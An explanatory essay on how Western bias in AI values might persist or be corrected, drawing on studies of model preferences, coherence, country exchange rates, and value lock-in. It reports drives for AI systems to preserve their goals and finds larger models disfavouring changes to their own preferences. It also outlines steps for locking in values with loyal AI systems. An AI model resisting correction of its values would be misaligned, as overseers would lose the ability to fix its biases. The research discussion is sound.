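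Omohundro calls such tendencies drives because systems will have them unless designers counteract them. He also discusses exceptions, such as a system that badly needs resources and might accept new goals in exchange for them. Bostrom likewise argues that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, including keeping their final goals intact.

A system that designs its own successor has the same reason to pass on its present values. Western bias might then persist because the older system intended it to, not just because both learned from similar text.

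### Which biases would yield to greater ability?

Performance gaps should be the easiest to close, because a system that learns more from each page needs less Zulu text to answer a medical question correctly in Zulu.

Whether a more capable system could correct its errors about other societies depends on what evidence exists. It could learn from cookbooks and blogs how Gujaratis eat khakhra, but norms that nobody has written down would be harder to learn. Reweighting can't help when a society has no passages in the sample, and reasoning brings current models only small gains on cultural tasks. To learn unwritten norms, the system would have to ask people, and someone would have to give it the means and a reason to do so.

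A system could easily detect that it always makes characters white and middle-class when their background isn't specified. Whether it then changed this default would depend on its goal. The default doesn't interfere with writing a believable story, but it is a fault if the system has to reflect the variety of its readers, and a more capable system should be better at fixing it.

A preference for independence over family duty is an error by the system's own standards only if it conflicts with something else the system values. People often give up prejudices because of such conflicts, for example when they care about fairness and realise they have been unfair to someone.

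Some of what looks like bias in a system's values may come from factual mistakes. A system might advise a Nigerian to take a job abroad because it underestimates how much daily help their parents need. Correcting that mistake would change the advice even if the system's values stayed the same. Researchers could estimate how common this is by giving a model accurate information about the consequences and measuring how far its advice moves towards local opinion.

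### Do models' values become more coherent with scale?

The argument about protecting goals applies only to systems with fairly stable goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported that language models develop coherent values as they grow. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving $500,000 or a 10% fall in global poverty. The outcomes came from a list of 500. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders.

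The team then estimated an average utility μ and a spread σ for every outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y was

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If x's average utility is one unit higher than y's, and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular.

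The utilities of larger models also resembled one another more. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from the same web pages, but moral convergence would produce the same pattern. Training capable models on separate bodies of text could help distinguish the two explanations.

Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to disfavor the reversal of their strongest preferences more. This fits the argument about protecting goals, but the models were choosing between written descriptions, and the researchers say their results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

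### Comparing lives across countries

The study's most widely discussed result concerns how GPT-4o values lives in different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Two groups are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life in the first country is worth e^2.3 (about ten) lives in the second.

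By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* gives the full order, from most to least valued, as Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. GPT-4o valued an American life at about a twentieth of a Nigerian one.

This ranking goes against Western countries, although GPT-4o's answers on the map of cultures were close to Finland's. A model can therefore express values common in the West without favouring Western people. GPT-4o may have learned from Western writing to prioritise people in poorer countries, though the experiment did not test this.

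The ranking depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same 11 countries using two scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model again favoured some countries. When the scale included "no preference", it chose that option for every pair.

The model may still have a leaning despite its neutral answer. Training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it might deny a preference if asked outright. But a forced choice can turn a slight leaning into a consistent ranking, and many real tasks allow equal treatment. The original question also didn't say that choosing one outcome ruled out the other, so a model could compare them as two pieces of news rather than choose whom to save.

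In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences persist when the task changes. Five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. The exchange rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

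A ratio of two utilities can swing widely when one of them is close to zero, so some of the most extreme shifts may mean little. But when the team measured the value of a life against large sums of money, it still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

The models' preferences between countries also changed with the task. The team asked them which of two countries had, for example, "better vibes" or more beautiful people. All five models leaned further towards the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) when they had no writing task than when they were writing a video script. An audit that uses such questions without a writing task may therefore overstate a model's usual preference for rich countries.

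The more capable models were not more consistent across tasks in this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death in six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings. A system that consistently protected its goals would do so in every setting.

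### A stricter test of coherence

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested coherence in *Incoherent Values?* by writing seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and comparing every version with the same 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The table shows how often this held across all seven versions of an outcome.

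| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence did not increase steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models in the table but lowered GLM-4.5's.

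The test is harsh because a single small dip in a sequence counts as a failure. Most choices did move in the right direction. But a model would also pass if it ignored the differences between versions and always gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.6 may have benefited from this leniency, since its average results changed little between versions.

Models were least coherent about personal freedom and religion. With reasoning, they met the condition in 39% of sequences about personal freedom and 43% of those about religion, compared with 89% for life and species. Societies disagree strongly about both, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce contradictions in their training data. Models' preferences may therefore be least settled on some of the questions where Western bias matters most.

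### Do these preferences affect behaviour?

Even a coherent ranking may not influence what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models, including which nationalities they would rather save. They then had the models write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low.

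AI judges that could not see which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which could easily be chance. In a separate comparison, they preferred work written after a direct appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore write better when a prompt asked them to, but promising them a preferred outcome did not have this effect.

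A model's preferences could affect more than the quality of its writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations, and a bias toward Western values is more likely to reach users through advice.

Current models seem to have broad preferences that are fairly stable, but the details change with the question and the task. These preferences are much less fixed than the goals in Omohundro's argument. Later systems could be more consistent, partly because developers may want them to be. Ajayi and colleagues propose rewarding coherence in training, since people can't rely on a system whose values change from case to case. If a developer did this before removing a Western bias, the bias could become more consistent too.

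### What people would want after reflection

Developers could avoid making today's values permanent by telling a system to act on better-considered ones. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful system. Roughly, the system would work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and act where those wishes agreed. For example, a father who smacks his son might no longer want to once he understood the evidence of harm.

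Developers would still have to decide whose wishes the system starts from. Suppose 80% of Americans and 20% of Nigerians would put a person's own career before the family's wishes. If reflection halved that difference, the figures would be 65% and 35%. Average support for putting career first would then be 62% if Americans made up 90% of the starting group, and 50% if the two countries counted equally. The choice of starting group would affect the result unless reflection removed the difference completely.

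The system also needs accurate knowledge of the people whose considered opinions it is predicting. Current models often get other societies' present opinions wrong, and the opinions those societies would hold after years of thought would be even harder to predict. Developers must also decide what counts as better reasoning, because the same person could reach different conclusions by thinking alone than by consulting elders.

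Mazeika and colleagues ran into a simpler version of the problem when they tried to change a model's values. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who discuss public questions. In their version, language models played all the members, using profiles sampled from US census data.

The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias also fell. An American assembly is a reasonable choice for questions about American policy, but using one as the source of values for a global system would leave out about 96% of the world's people, so correcting one bias would introduce another. People who disagree about the right target would then disagree about which group to start with.

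### How values could become permanent

Value lock-in would make any remaining bias much harder to correct. *AGI and Lock-in* defines it as a change after which powerful actors hold only a small part of the range of values they might otherwise have held, and are very unlikely to adopt others. The essay focuses mainly on lock-in lasting millions of years or more, which it argues AI could make possible.

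1. **Store the values.** A written constitution can't answer every new question, but an AI system that understands its purpose could judge new cases. Digital copies can also correct one another. If each of five copies of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of damage, the majority will be wrong only about once in 100,000 cases. Copies in many places would protect the values against local disasters.
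2. **Build AI systems that pursue them.** Researchers don't yet know how to do this reliably. But the systems would need only human-level ability, and an institution that already dominated the world could afford slow and expensive methods. The systems' values would only have to be close enough to the intended ones.
3. **Prevent the values from drifting.** A system has to learn about the world, and learning might change its goals. The institution could regularly reset systems to an earlier state, have unchanged copies supervise them, and let many copies vote on difficult cases. It could even ban research in philosophy that might lead them to question their values.
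4. **Prevent outsiders from interfering.** A dominant institution could use loyal AI systems to watch for rivals and stop them from building powerful weapons. It could also spread copies of everything it needs across the Earth, and later into space.

Past regimes often fell because rulers died, supporters rebelled or foreign armies invaded. An institution run by loyal machines, with no rivals, would avoid all three.

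The essay treats the first and last steps as solid and the middle two as less certain. It argues that lock-in is feasible but says much less about how likely it is. People might never agree to create such an institution. Without one, competition could keep values changing, because systems that build successors quickly might outgrow those that carefully check whether each successor shares their values.

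The essay's argument applies to any value, though it does not discuss Western bias. If governments made AI systems responsible for enforcing an agreement and interpreting words like "freedom" and "family" in new situations, the systems' Western interpretations could become permanent along with the agreement, even if nobody intended to preserve the bias. The essay also suggests that an institution could become more stable over centuries without any clear moment of lock-in, so people might not notice when their last good chance to correct the bias had passed.

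### Faithful successors and free ones

Letting successors revise their values would reduce the risk of lock-in, but they might also discard good ones. Suppose a model has learned from mostly Western text both to be honest and to put individual ambition before family duty. A successor that keeps its predecessor's values will keep both, while one that is free to revise them might drop the preference for ambition but might also drop honesty.

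A developer couldn't avoid this by telling the successor to discard every view that came from the West. For example, current models share Americans' relatively low tolerance of corporal punishment, and the harm it does to children is a reason to keep that view wherever it came from.

The checks against drift have a similar problem. *AGI and Lock-in* describes signs that new information has changed a system's values and not just its knowledge. One sign is that a less-informed copy of the system, after reading a fair summary, is confident that the new judgement breaks a rule it never wanted broken. A copy with a strong individualist lean could reject a sound correction for that reason. Another sign is that the system reaches different conclusions when the same arguments are presented in a different order. This check is less likely to favour the old values, but a consistently biased system could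 still pass it.

A system could instead have some fixed values and an approved way of changing the rest. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might resist every source of change except a few, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A developer could similarly keep honesty and basic human rights fixed, while changing how a model advises families based on discussions among people in many countries.

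This would reduce the conflict, but someone would still have to decide which values to fix and who may change the others. If only people in the company's home country could vote, they might keep the Western bias because most of them share it.
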